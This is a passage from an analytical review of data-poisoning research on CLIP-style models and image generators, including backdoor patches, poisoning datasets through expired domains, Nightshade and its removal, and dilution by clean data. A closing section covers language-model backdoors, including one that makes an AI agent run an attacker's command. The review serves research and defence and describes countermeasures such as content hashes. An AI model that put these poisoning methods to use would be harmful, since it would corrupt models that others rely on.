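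Later papers report much higher rates. On the same dataset, *CleanCLIP* (2023) found a success rate of 98.1% with 300 poisoned pairs and 95.3% with only 75. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, reached 100% at the 0.01% rate. They describe their work as a successful reproduction of Carlini and Terzis, but they changed the set-up in several ways:

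| | Carlini and Terzis | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 3 million | 2.3 million (many links had died) |
| Poisoned pairs | 300 | About 230 |
| Target class | Random | "Banana", a frequent word in the dataset |
| False captions | Taken from the dataset | Templates such as "a photo of a banana" |
| Training algorithm | SGD with momentum, learning rate 0.0002 | AdamW, learning rate 0.001 |
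| Success rate | About 50% | 100% |

The captions are one likely cause. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with sentences such as "a photo of a banana", so Huang and colleagues trained the model to link the patch with the exact wording used in the test. Captions from the dataset contain the class name but may describe something else. Carlini and Terzis mention one for "basketball" that describes a basketball hoop on a rural home. But caption choice can't be the whole explanation. According to *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), *CleanCLIP* also took its false captions from the training set, and its backdoors worked almost every time.

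The choice of target class may matter more. Many ImageNet classes are particular breeds or tools that rarely appear in three million web captions, and models trained on so little data recognise few of them. Huang and colleagues' models labelled only about 17% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. If a model can't connect a class name with real pictures of that class, it may not connect the name with a patch either.

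One of Carlini and Terzis's measurements fits this explanation. At the 0.01% rate, two unrelated images with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary images. So the models had learned to treat patched images as alike, even though they produced the attacker's label only half the time. They had probably learned only a weak association between the patch and the class name.

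The training algorithm could also contribute. AdamW adjusts each weight's steps to the size of its recent gradients, which may help a model learn from a feature that appears in one pair out of ten thousand. These set-ups differ in too many ways to show how much each change matters. Even the position of the patch has a large effect. With more than about 300 poisoned pairs, Carlini and Terzis found that a patch in random positions produced a much stronger backdoor than one that was always in the same corner. They had expected random positions to be harder to learn, which was the case with 75 poisoned pairs.

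The near-perfect results don't hold for every model. When Huang and colleagues used a vision transformer as the image encoder, they poisoned ten times as many pairs to reach 99.8%. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* reports 78% for backdoors. The original 50% is best read as an average over arbitrary targets, and it is safer for a builder to assume that attackers will pick easier targets.

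### How outsiders can change a published dataset

In all of these experiments, the researchers added the poisoned pairs themselves, but a real attacker has to get them into someone else's dataset. One way is to publish them and hope that a crawler collects them and a filter keeps them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a more dependable route that works after the dataset's makers have finished collecting and filtering.

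Most large image-text datasets are lists of web addresses and captions. Including the images would take up too much storage and raise copyright and privacy problems, so each user downloads them separately, sometimes years after the list was made. By then, some website owners have let their domain names expire. Anyone can buy an expired name and decide what appears at the old addresses. The buyer can't change the captions, which are fixed in the list, but can create a mismatch by putting a different picture at an address whose caption mentions the target class.

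Carlini and colleagues simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose ten unrelated images and a wrong class for each. For each class, they found 1,000 images that were hosted on domains for sale and had captions mentioning the class, then replaced them with the chosen image. Buying all the domains would have cost less than $1,000. A model trained on the altered dataset gave the wrong label to six of the ten images, although each had only 1,000 poisoned pairs among 400 million.

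They also paired ten harmless images with captions that the dataset had marked as unsafe. Stable Diffusion's safety filter uses a CLIP model to recognise sexual content, and nine of the images would have triggered the filter if it had used the poisoned model. An attacker could use this method to make a service block a particular harmless picture.

At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any of the datasets studied for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Larger shares cost disproportionately more, since the attacker buys the domains with the most images per dollar first. New datasets are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, anyone could already buy domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000 in total.

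The attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. To find out how many do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Conceptual Captions, by then about five years old, still had at least 29 such downloads a month.

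"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports no sign that anyone had bought expired domains to poison a dataset. Among the Conceptual Captions domains with more than ten images, only one had both a new owner and visibly different images, and that owner was a speculator who showed advertisements. A search of LAION-400M found nothing malicious, though it covered only a sample of domains. About 183 million of the dataset's images had changed at least slightly within a year of its release, which would make malicious changes hard to spot.

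Mismatched pairs also arise by accident. Huang and colleagues found pairs in Conceptual Captions where the website had replaced the picture with a notice that the image was no longer available. The dataset still listed the old captions, so these pairs had become mismatched after the dataset's makers checked them.

Datasets that copy live pages at scheduled times have a related weakness. Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but a snapshot taken before they remove a false edit keeps it permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimate that a well-timed attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, though the estimate ignores obstacles such as bans and limits on editing. This mainly threatens text datasets, although some image-text datasets also include pictures from Wikipedia.

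### Content hashes

Carlini and colleagues recommend that dataset makers publish a cryptographic hash of every image. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice nobody can create a different file with the same code. The download program computes the hash of each image it receives and discards the image if its hash doesn't match the published one. The makers of six datasets, including Conceptual Captions and the main parts of LAION-5B, added hashes after the researchers contacted them. The researchers also added a checking option to the most popular download program.

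Checking images against their original hashes stops the expired-domain attack completely, but it discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in the original Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably just changed size or format. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but attackers can construct a different image that passes. The makers of LAION-400M left the check optional, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to users preferring an accurate model to a secure one.

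The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no new flaw in security methods. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks, and that three new ones had appeared without hashes even after they published their warning. Their reply is a convincing argument that the attack matters in practice. But the reviewers' point limits the result, since a builder who keeps a private copy of the images or checks hashes is safe from this route.

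Hashes also can't reveal whether an image fitted its caption in the first place. A matching hash shows only that the image is the one the dataset's makers saw, so if an attacker's pair was online before they collected it, its hash will match. Carlini and colleagues suggest a partial defense, which is to trust a pair only if it appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to poison more sites, but this rule would also discard most unusual images.

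### A backdoor without an attacker

Huang and colleagues found what seems to be an unintentional backdoor in Conceptual Captions. They ran their detector for poisoned images, which a later section covers, on the dataset without adding any poison. The highest-ranked images included many similar pictures with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". There were 798 of them, about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the poisoning rate in the standard backdoor experiments.

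To test whether models had learned these pictures as a trigger, they used optimisation to search for a pattern that would make any image match the caption. When they added the pattern to ImageNet test photographs, it worked on 92.4% of them with their own model and 98.9% with a public model trained on CC12M, a larger dataset of the same type.

A program like this can sometimes find a pattern that fools a model even when no backdoor exists. As a control, Huang and colleagues ran the same search twice for "a photo of great white shark", and the resulting patterns worked only 45% and 13% of the time. This supports their conclusion, but the control wasn't quite fair, because the search for the cake pattern started from one of the birthday cake pictures, while the shark searches started from random values. A model might match a photograph with the cake pattern on it to the cake caption simply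 because it recognises the cake. A fairer control would have started from a real picture of a shark.

As far as the caption shows, these pairs aren't mismatched, since the pictures do seem to be icons of birthday cakes. Repetition made the association this strong, and a filter that compares each image with its caption would probably keep them. The simple rule that Jia and colleagues used for ALIGN, dropping any text shared by more than ten images, would have removed all 798.

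## Deliberate mismatch as an attack on image generators

The attacks on contrastive models affect either one photograph or images that carry a trigger, so most users never see the fault. An attack on an image generator can target an everyday word, so that anyone who asks for a dog gets a cat. The best-studied attack of this kind is Nightshade, which a laboratory at the University of Chicago built for artists who don't want companies to train on their work.

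Many people had assumed that image generators were too big to poison. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier backdoor attack on diffusion models that needed to poison half of the training set.

### How few images each concept has

Shan and colleagues argue that an attacker only has to outweigh the part of the dataset about the chosen concept. They use the term "concept sparsity" for how small that part is. To measure it, they counted nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B with 600 million pairs. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared in less than 0.04% of the pairs, or fewer than 240,000. Some words that are popular in prompts are even rarer, such as "alien", which appeared in 0.0087%, or about 52,000 pairs.

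A generator also learns about dogs from captions that mention puppies, so Shan and colleagues made a second count that included related words. This raised the share of pairs for "dragon" from 0.049% to 0.104% and for "portrait" from 0.17% to 3.28%, but more than 92% of concepts still had less than 0.2% of the pairs. The second count also better predicted how easily an attack would succeed.

Concept sparsity makes such attacks plausible, but it doesn't explain why a few hundred mismatched pairs would be enough to overcome even 50,000 clean ones.

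### Visibly wrong captions

The first experiment used dirty-label poison, such as captions about dogs paired with pictures of cats. Shan and colleagues attacked 121 concepts (91 common objects and 30 art styles). They trained one model from scratch on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions. They also updated three existing generators (Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd) with 100,000 pairs each from LAION. An attack succeeded when the generated image didn't show the requested concept, according to either a CLIP classifier or human raters.

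| Training | Average clean pairs related to the concept | Poisoned pairs | Success (CLIP) | Success (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 2,260 | 500 | 77% | 82% |
| From scratch | 2,260 | 1,000 | 92% | 98% |
| Updating a trained model | 986,000 in the original training | 750 | 85% | 85% |
| Updating a trained model | 986,000 in the original training | 1,000 | above 90% | above 90% |

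Unpoisoned models failed the CLIP check less than 8% of the time. The measure slightly overstates the attack's success, because it counts an incoherent picture as a success even if the picture doesn't show a cat.

In the model trained from scratch, 500 poisoned pairs made up about 18% of the pairs related to the concept, yet about 80% of the images came out wrong. A generator that reproduced the mix in its training data would go wrong about 18% of the time. Shan and colleagues suggest that ordinary pairs partly cancel each other out because photographs of dogs and their captions vary, while poisoned pairs are consistent with one another. Some of the gap may also come from how the clean pairs were counted, since many of the 2,260 mention only a related word.

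The figure of 986,000 makes the results for the updated models look more surprising than they are. If the 100,000 new pairs resembled LAION-Aesthetic, only about 160 of them related to a typical concept, so 1,000 poisoned pairs outnumbered them about six to one. The poison's effect depended mainly on the other data in the update, and the original training gave limited protection. A company that updates its model with far more data would be harder to attack. The next section covers how the number of poisoned pairs needed grows.

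Styles were easier to corrupt than objects, probably because a style fills the whole picture and an object only part of it.

### Images that look correctly captioned

Nightshade uses clean-label poison, aimed at the encoder that compresses each image before training. It slightly changes a picture of a dog so that a person still sees a dog, but the encoder's output resembles its output for a cat. The caption "dog" still matches the visible picture, so the pair is mismatched only inside the generator.

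On all four models, Nightshade succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time with 50 poisoned pairs and more than 84% of the time with 200. Shan and colleagues put the number needed for a successful attack at about 100, less than a fifth of what the dirty-label version needed. They also tried adapting Glaze, the laboratory's earlier tool for disguising an artist's style, which took 800 pairs. Nightshade needs fewer because it makes the poisoned images for a concept closely consistent with each other, so their effects on the model add up.

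Even the images that passed the check were often poor; one showed a dog with six legs. People rated only 40% of the "correct" images as usable after 25 poisoned pairs, and 20% after 50. The cross-attention maps also changed. In a model with a poisoned concept of "hat", the map for that word highlighted the shape of a banana.

Rewording the prompt doesn't get around the attack. Prompts that put the concept in a new setting, style or colour failed about 90% of the time, about as often as plain prompts. The attack also damaged concepts that nobody had poisoned. The table shows how often SDXL failed on other concepts, grouped by how far their text embeddings are from the poisoned concept's.

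| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in the group | 100 poisoned pairs | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Above 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The results in the last row are no worse than an unpoisoned model's, so a single attack doesn't affect most of the vocabulary. The damage also depends on more than the distance between words. Poisoning "fantasy art" also corrupted pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy painter, but not those in the style of Van Gogh.

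*On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025) also found that the effects of an attack can spread to other prompts. It studied attackers who want harmless prompts to produce unsafe pictures, and identified similarity between concepts as an important cause of the spread. The spread is a drawback for these attackers because they want to stay hidden, but it makes the attack more powerful for someone who wants to discourage scraping.

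### When the whole model degrades

Poisoning many concepts at once can damage a generator's output for every prompt. Shan and colleagues poisoned randomly chosen concepts in SDXL with 100 pairs each. With 250 concepts poisoned, the average CLIP score between prompts and images fell from 0.33 to 0.24, and FID (lower is better) rose from 15.0 to 39.6. Both scores were worse than those of a generator from 2017. With 500 concepts poisoned, the scores were 0.21 and 47.4, close to the 0.20 and 49.4 of a program that outputs random noise.

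These attacks need few poisoned pairs per concept, but the total becomes large when they target many concepts. Poisoning 250 concepts took 25,000 pairs, and poisoning 500 took 50,000. If the model was also trained on 100,000 clean pairs, as in the other experiments, poisoned pairs made up a fifth of the data for 250 concepts and a third for 500.

In *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), Ding, Li and colleagues, including several of Nightshade's creators, offer a theory of this collapse, which they call implosion. They treat cross-attention, the part of the generator that connects words with regions of the picture, as a problem of matching two graphs. One graph has a point for each possible image embedding, with links that show how similar the images are. The other does the same for text. The generator must find the image point that belongs to each text point,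 and the training pairs are examples of correct matches.

Some sets of examples are harder to fit than others. For $N$ training pairs with image embeddings $x_i$ and caption embeddings $y_i$, Ding and colleagues define the alignment difficulty as

$$\text{AD} = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i} D(x_i,y_i) \;+\; \frac{1-\alpha}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\bigl|D_{\text{img}}(x_i,x_k)-D_{\text{txt}}(y_i,y_k)\bigr|$$

Each $D$ is a distance between 0 and 1. The first term is the average distance between an image and its own caption. The second is large when similar images have dissimilar captions, or the reverse. The weight α is 0.8 in most of their calculations.

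Consider an invented dataset of five dog pairs and five bus pairs, with a distance of 0 within a concept and 1 between concepts. With correct captions, the difficulty is 0. Replacing one dog picture with a bus picture but keeping its caption raises the first average to 0.1, because one pair in ten is wrong. The altered pair also conflicts with each of the other nine, since its picture belongs with the buses and its caption with the dogs. That affects 18 of the 100 comparisons in the second term, so the total is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.116.

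In a dataset with thousands of concepts, most comparisons don't involve dogs or buses, so poisoning one concept hardly changes the second term. The difficulty rises by at most about αρ, where ρ is the poisoned share of the data. In one test, Ding and colleagues put 200 poisoned pairs among 20,000, which could add at most about 0.008 to a clean value of about 0.44. The model can therefore learn the false association as easily as the true one, without losing anything else. They observed this when a model with "bird" poisoned drew chandeliers when asked for birds, while a model with "fish" poisoned still drew birds correctly.

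The training data become harder to learn as the number of poisoned concepts grows into the hundreds. Ding and colleagues suggest that the difficulty eventually exceeds what the network can learn, and that the network then produces a weighted average of conflicting images. An average of a bird, a chandelier and a bicycle has no recognizable subject. This explanation depends on the network's limited capacity, because a network that fitted its data perfectly would draw either a bird, a chandelier or a bicycle each time.

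To test the theory, they updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50,000 pairs, including 40 poisoned ones for each attacked concept. They called an image usable if it passed thresholds for both CLIP score and visual appeal.

| Poisoned concepts | Poisoned share of data | Difficulty, dirty-label | Usable images, dirty-label | Difficulty, clean-label | Usable images, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
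| 0 | 0% | 0.441 | 88% | 0.441 | 88% |
| 100 | 8% | 0.470 | 58% | 0.446 | 66% |
| 250 | 20% | 0.515 | 42% | 0.453 | 55% |
| 500 | 40% | 0.592 | 36% | 0.465 | 47% |

Unpoisoned concepts degraded about as much as the poisoned ones, which confirms that the damage is general. The theory has weaker support. Ding and colleagues prove that, when concepts are well separated, some choice of poisoned data makes the difficulty rise with the number of poisoned concepts. They only conjecture that the model then collapses, and they can't say at what difficulty this happens.

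The table also does not show that the number of concepts is what matters, because each additional concept added 40 poisoned pairs. As the attack grew, the second term of the formula, which measures conflict between pairs, fell slightly. The whole increase came from the first term, the average mismatch between images and captions. A better test would spread the same number of poisoned pairs over few concepts in one model and many in another.

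The measure is also a poor guide to damage when comparing clean-label with dirty-label poison. Clean-label poison on 500 concepts had a lower difficulty than dirty-label poison on 100 concepts (0.465 against 0.470) but did more damage. Ding and colleagues computed the distances with CLIP, which probably still classifies the altered dog as a dog, so the measure misses much of what the generator's encoder detects.

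Random mismatches seem to do much less harm than deliberate ones at similar rates. With more than 7.5% of the data corrupted, some of Chen and colleagues' scores could still beat the clean model's, while 8% poison did serious damage in this study. The two studies trained and scored their models very differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

"Implosion" also describes some models better than others. With 500 concepts poisoned, 12% of the images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 were usable, and many of the rest were a single block of colour. SDXL produced 38% usable images. A model trained from scratch still produced 48%, compared with 73% when clean, and did no worse with 500 poisoned concepts than with 250. Ben Zhao, who leads the laboratory, told an audience that a model with 500 poisoned prompts can generate only random pixels, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning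 the machine*. His description is close to Shan and colleagues' result with 100 pairs per concept, but most of the later models with 40 pairs per concept were not that badly damaged.

### Poisoning as protection

Artists who object to AI training currently have to rely on requests, such as joining opt-out lists or marking a website as closed to AI crawlers. Compliance is voluntary, and nobody can reliably check it. In a statement quoted by MediaNama (2024), Nightshade's developers say that opt-out lists "can be easily ignored with zero consequences". *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* (Nanda, 2026) reports that scrapers targeted Cara, a social platform for artists, three times in August 2026 despite its "NoAI" tags. Its founder, the photographer Zhang Jingna, faced financial costs and stress.

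Shan and colleagues propose poisoning images to deter scraping. If scraped images might damage a model, scraping becomes riskier and buying a licence more attractive. The developers told MediaNama that they want to raise the cost of training on unlicensed data, not to break models. Artists can't know which sites a company will scrape, but even a small number of altered images can have an effect. Shan and colleagues add that the tool can work even if a company detects the altered images, because the company then leaves them out of its training data, as the artist wanted.

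In the experiments, the altered images for one concept all resembled the same false concept to the encoder. Artists may not be that coordinated. If one artist's dogs resemble cats to the encoder and another's resemble buses, the effects should partly cancel, unless the tool picks the same false concept for everyone. Shan and colleagues suggest that owners could agree on which terms to poison, as Disney might with others on "Mermaid".

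Poisoning is also indiscriminate, affecting both companies that ignored an opt-out and research groups that used an old public dataset in good faith.

### Removing the protection

A company could also remove the alterations and train on the pictures. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) showed how to detect the alterations and then remove them. Nightshade is public, so anyone can use it to make altered images and train a network to recognise what it adds. LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. A single LightShed model also recognised alterations from other tools, including Glaze.

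Detection works so well because the alterations are more regular than the pictures. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes them as structured patterns with few degrees of freedom, and therefore suggests exploring less regular designs. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that ordinary image-editing models, not only specialised tools, can remove protective alterations.

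These results undermine the argument that detection serves the artist, since a company can now detect an altered picture and still use it. In TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025), the researchers say that the tools offer a "false sense of protection". Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists who use Nightshade are still at risk of having their work used without consent. However, a company would have to knowingly remove the alterations, which is harder to excuse than overlooking an opt-out list. The extra step also raises the company's costs, which was the stated aim.

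Nightshade's developers warned at its release that AI companies would find ways around it, and that its changes are more visible on art with flat colours and smooth backgrounds. They can release stronger versions, but those won't help with pictures that someone has already downloaded, because a company can keep an altered picture until there is a way to remove the changes.

A company that accidentally trains on poisoned data can also restore a copy of the model saved before the attack, which Ding and colleagues call the practical remedy. It then loses only what it spent on one update. That may still be a deterrent, but a much smaller one than losing the whole model.

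### Does the poison transfer?

Nightshade has to mislead a generator's encoder, but an artist can't inspect the encoder in a company's private generator. Shan and colleagues tested whether poison made with one of their four models would work when another was trained on it, using 200 poisoned pairs. The success rate ranged from 72% to 90%, compared with 87% to 96% when the two models were the same. Poison made with SDXL transferred best, with success rates of at least 85%.

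Wu (who also worked on Nightshade) and colleagues were more pessimistic in their 2025 study of poisoned captioning. They wrote that clean-label attacks like Nightshade need full access to the diffusion model, which suggests that they expect such attacks to transfer poorly to private models.

Even if the earlier result is sound, it may be weak evidence about current generators. All four models used date from 2023 or earlier, and some have closely related encoders. Ding and colleagues note that SDXL's encoder has the same design as those of earlier Stable Diffusion models but was newly trained. Good transfer between such models doesn't show that the poison would work on a newer encoder of a different design.

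### Use and real-world effect

Many artists have tried these tools. Shan and colleagues report 250,000 downloads of Nightshade in its first five days, and University of Chicago Magazine gives almost seven million for Glaze. Glaze, however, protects against someone who fine-tunes a private copy of a generator on 10 or 20 pictures by one artist, so its downloads are weak evidence of how much Nightshade poison is online. In November 2026 the University of Chicago's *Glaze* website still offered both tools, including a version of Glaze modified to resist a new attack. Wu and colleagues also plan to release Hemlock, a tool for artists that uses their attack on captioning models.

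Nobody has shown that Nightshade has damaged a commercial generator. Shan and colleagues and Ding and colleagues measured its effects only on models they had trained or updated themselves, with poison they had added. Download counts don't show how many altered pictures artists posted, how many a company scraped, or how many remained after filtering. A company might also notice a bad update, return to the older model and never mention it, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that the poison has had no effect.

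## Does more clean data dilute a fixed number of poisoned pairs?

Experiments support different answers for different attacks, apparently because clean data only dilutes poison that it contradicts. People who trust scale tend to focus on the proportion of bad pairs. In the linear model of absorption, the harm depends on the clean fraction η, so 300 bad pairs matter far less among 300 million than among 3 million. Carlini and Terzis focus on the number of bad pairs instead, and conclude that a larger dataset does not stop an attack. If they are right, a larger dataset helps the attacker, who has more places to publish poisoned pairs and needs no more of them.

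### Backdoors in growing datasets

Carlini and Terzis planted their patch backdoor in datasets of 50,000 to 3 million pairs. Measuring the attack success rate at every size would have taken too much compute, so they trained eight models per setting and measured the similarity between each model's embeddings of two patched images. Their score is roughly the number of standard deviations by which this similarity exceeds the similarity between two ordinary images.

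With 300 poisoned pairs, the score stayed about the same at every dataset size, even though the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 pairs, it was stable in datasets of up to a million pairs but dropped at two and three million. Carlini and Terzis suggest that once a dataset has enough poisoned pairs, it can grow without weakening the attack.

A minimum poisoning rate would explain these results equally well. The 75 pairs worked at a rate of 0.0075% and weakened at 0.00375%. If the attack needs a rate between those two, 300 pairs would start to weaken once the dataset reached somewhere between 4 and 8 million pairs, but the largest dataset tested had 3 million. The score is also an imperfect measure of attack success, since 300 pairs among 3 million gave a high score but produced the attacker's label only half the time.

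The attacks on single photographs are no clearer. The success rate was 40% with three poisoned pairs among 3 million and 20% with 15 among 15 million. If success depends on the number of poisoned pairs, the second attack should have done better, and if it depends on their proportion, the two should have done equally well. The difference could be chance, and the two datasets also differ in content. When Carlini and colleagues altered LAION-400M, they used 1,000 pairs per photograph and changed the label of six photographs out of ten. Compared with the 3-million-pair attack, they used over 300 times as many poisoned pairs in a dataset about 130 times as large. That result fits the view that proportion matters, but fewer pairs might have worked too.

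*ToxicTextCLIP* varied the dataset size at a fixed poisoning rate and reports that its attack remained effective on large datasets. Both views predict this, because the number of poisoned pairs grew with the dataset.

In Carlini and Terzis's tests, larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on models with 1 million parameters, worked on some with 5 million, and always worked on those with 30 million. Builders usually train larger models on larger datasets, so the extra capacity could offset some of the dilution.

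### Everyday words in image generators

More clean data does dilute an attack on an ordinary word. Shan and colleagues tested this on the generator they had trained from scratch by adding clean pairs related to the concept under attack. The number of Nightshade images needed for 90% success rose linearly with the number of clean pairs and averaged 2% of that number.

This makes common words much harder to attack than rare ones. The table applies the 2% figure to LAION-Aesthetic, the 600-million-pair dataset in which Shan and colleagues counted concepts.

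| Concept | Clean pairs related to it | 2% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 72,000 | 1,440 |
| Anime | 216,000 | 4,320 |
| Dragon | 624,000 | 12,480 |
| Night | 10.1 million | 203,000 |
| Portrait | 19.7 million | 394,000 |

If the dataset doubled with the same mix of subjects, each number in the last column would double too, so clean data does dilute this kind of poison. But the attacker's share of the whole dataset can still be tiny, such as 0.00024% for "alien".

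These are rough estimates because they extrapolate from a model trained on about a million pairs. The 2% figure is approximate even for that model. A typical concept in it had 2,260 related pairs, so 2% would be about 45 poisoned pairs, but in the main experiments 50 poisoned pairs succeeded only 70% to 80% of the time.

### Why earlier training gives little protection

The 2% figure does not hold for pretrained generators. These models had seen an average of 986,000 clean pairs related to each concept, so at 2% an attacker would have needed almost 20,000 Nightshade images. About 100 were enough, as they were for the model trained from scratch.

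The reason is that each training step responds only to the data in the current batch. Earlier pairs affect the result only through the weights they left behind. As a simplified illustration, let a single number $w$ stand for what the model draws when asked for a dog, with 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. If each step moves $w$ a fraction λ of the way towards the average answer $\bar{y}$ in the current data, then after $t$ steps

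$$w_t = \bar{y} + (1-\lambda)^t\,(w_0 - \bar{y})$$

The starting value $w_0$ is 0 for any model that has properly learned what dogs look like, whether from 2,260 pictures or 986,000, and its influence shrinks with every step. In the updates with 100,000 pairs, 1,000 mislabelled pairs would have outnumbered the related clean pairs by about six to one, which brings $\bar{y}$ to 0.86.

Real networks keep more of their earlier knowledge than this, especially if the update is short, but data from the current phase of training still dilutes the poison more than earlier data does.

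### Clean training after the attack

The same reasoning suggests that later clean data should gradually remove the poison. Shan and colleagues tested this on a Stable Diffusion 2 model that they had poisoned with 500 pairs. After they trained it on 200,000 more clean pairs, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

This is weaker evidence of persistence than it looks. The clean pairs were drawn at random from LAION-5B, so only about 330 would relate to a typical concept, fewer than the 500 poisoned ones. Going by the 2% figure, outweighing 500 Nightshade images would take 25,000 related pairs, or about 15 million random ones. The 2% figure comes from training on clean and poisoned pairs together, so the number actually needed could be quite different.

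Clean pairs work even less directly against a backdoor, because they don't contain the trigger and so can't teach the model the correct match for an image that does. *CleanCLIP* therefore also trains the model to match each clean image, and each clean caption, with an altered copy of itself. This lowered the average attack success rate to 21.65% with 10,000 clean pairs and 7.21% with 100,000. With 10,000 pairs, patch triggers remained much more effective than triggers that affect the whole image.

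*Perturb and Recover* (2024) found that this cleaning method could not remove a trigger made of stripes, which look quite different from the alterations the method uses. The paper's own method removed the stripes completely, even when the clean pairs were synthetic. The choice of method can matter more than the amount of clean data.

### Evidence from language models

The strongest evidence that poisoning depends on the number of poisoned samples, rather than their share of the data, comes from language models, which learn from text alone and have a different training task. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, while 100 were not. The largest model trained on more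 than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

Model size and dataset size rose together in this comparison, so the larger models' greater capacity might have hidden some dilution. But Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, with similar results. When they fine-tuned a finished model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Further training on clean text alone did slowly weaken a backdoor.

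*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared models of different sizes while keeping the amount of text and the poisoned share (0.1%) fixed. The backdoor made an AI agent run an attacker's command. After further clean training, it worked at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of test prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for the one with 4 billion. This agrees with Carlini and Terzis's finding that larger models are easier to backdoor.

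Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a prompt contained the name Michael. Training on these examples alone had no effect. When they added 100,000 similar clean examples, the model answered 72% of such prompts in German.

They found the same effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The poisoned images were 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch, all labelled 7. The classifier then labelled 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised that share to 60.5%, because the model learns from the clean digits to associate the false label with the patch rather than the digit.

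Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + m\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $m$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how hard it is for training to link the poisoned output to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. More clean data can't raise the strength above 0.77, a limit that depends only on $n_p$ and $c$. With 500 poisoned examples, the limit is 0.25.

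A web dataset already has millions of images without the attacker's patch, so a CLIP backdoor probably gets this benefit from the start. More clean pairs would then make little difference, as the count view predicts. But the formula leaves out Clarke and colleagues' own finding that further clean data weakened the backdoor when poisoned examples became so rare that a training batch had fewer than one on average.

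### Two theories of dilution

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) examines how much a model's performance on clean data worsens when its training data is poisoned. It doesn't measure whether an attack succeeds, but its theory shows how the same poisoned share can do different amounts of damage depending on how much clean data accompanies it.

The learner is a linear model that estimates $P$ separate quantities from $D$ examples, each concerning one quantity picked at random. The probability that a clean example is larger than $t$ is $t^{-q}$, so a smaller $q$ means more very large examples. A share ε of the examples is poisoned with false answers. To limit the damage, the learner caps the influence of every example at τ. Lowering the cap reduces the poison's influence but also wastes information from large clean examples.

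Suppose first that $P$ grows in step with $D$, so each quantity only ever has a few clean examples. A poisoned example then has too little competition, and causes an error of order $\tau^2$ in the quantity it hits. The number of quantities hit is proportional to ε, so the total damage is

$$K\tau^{-q} + C\,\varepsilon\,\tau^{2}$$

where $K$ and $C$ are constants. The best cap makes the two terms about equal, which gives a τ proportional to $\varepsilon^{-1/(q+2)}$ and damage proportional to $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$.

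Now suppose that every quantity has plenty of examples. Each one receives some poison, but the clean examples dilute it to an error of order $\varepsilon\tau$, which the loss then squares:

$$\left(A\,\tau^{-(q-1)} + B\,\varepsilon\,\tau\right)^2$$

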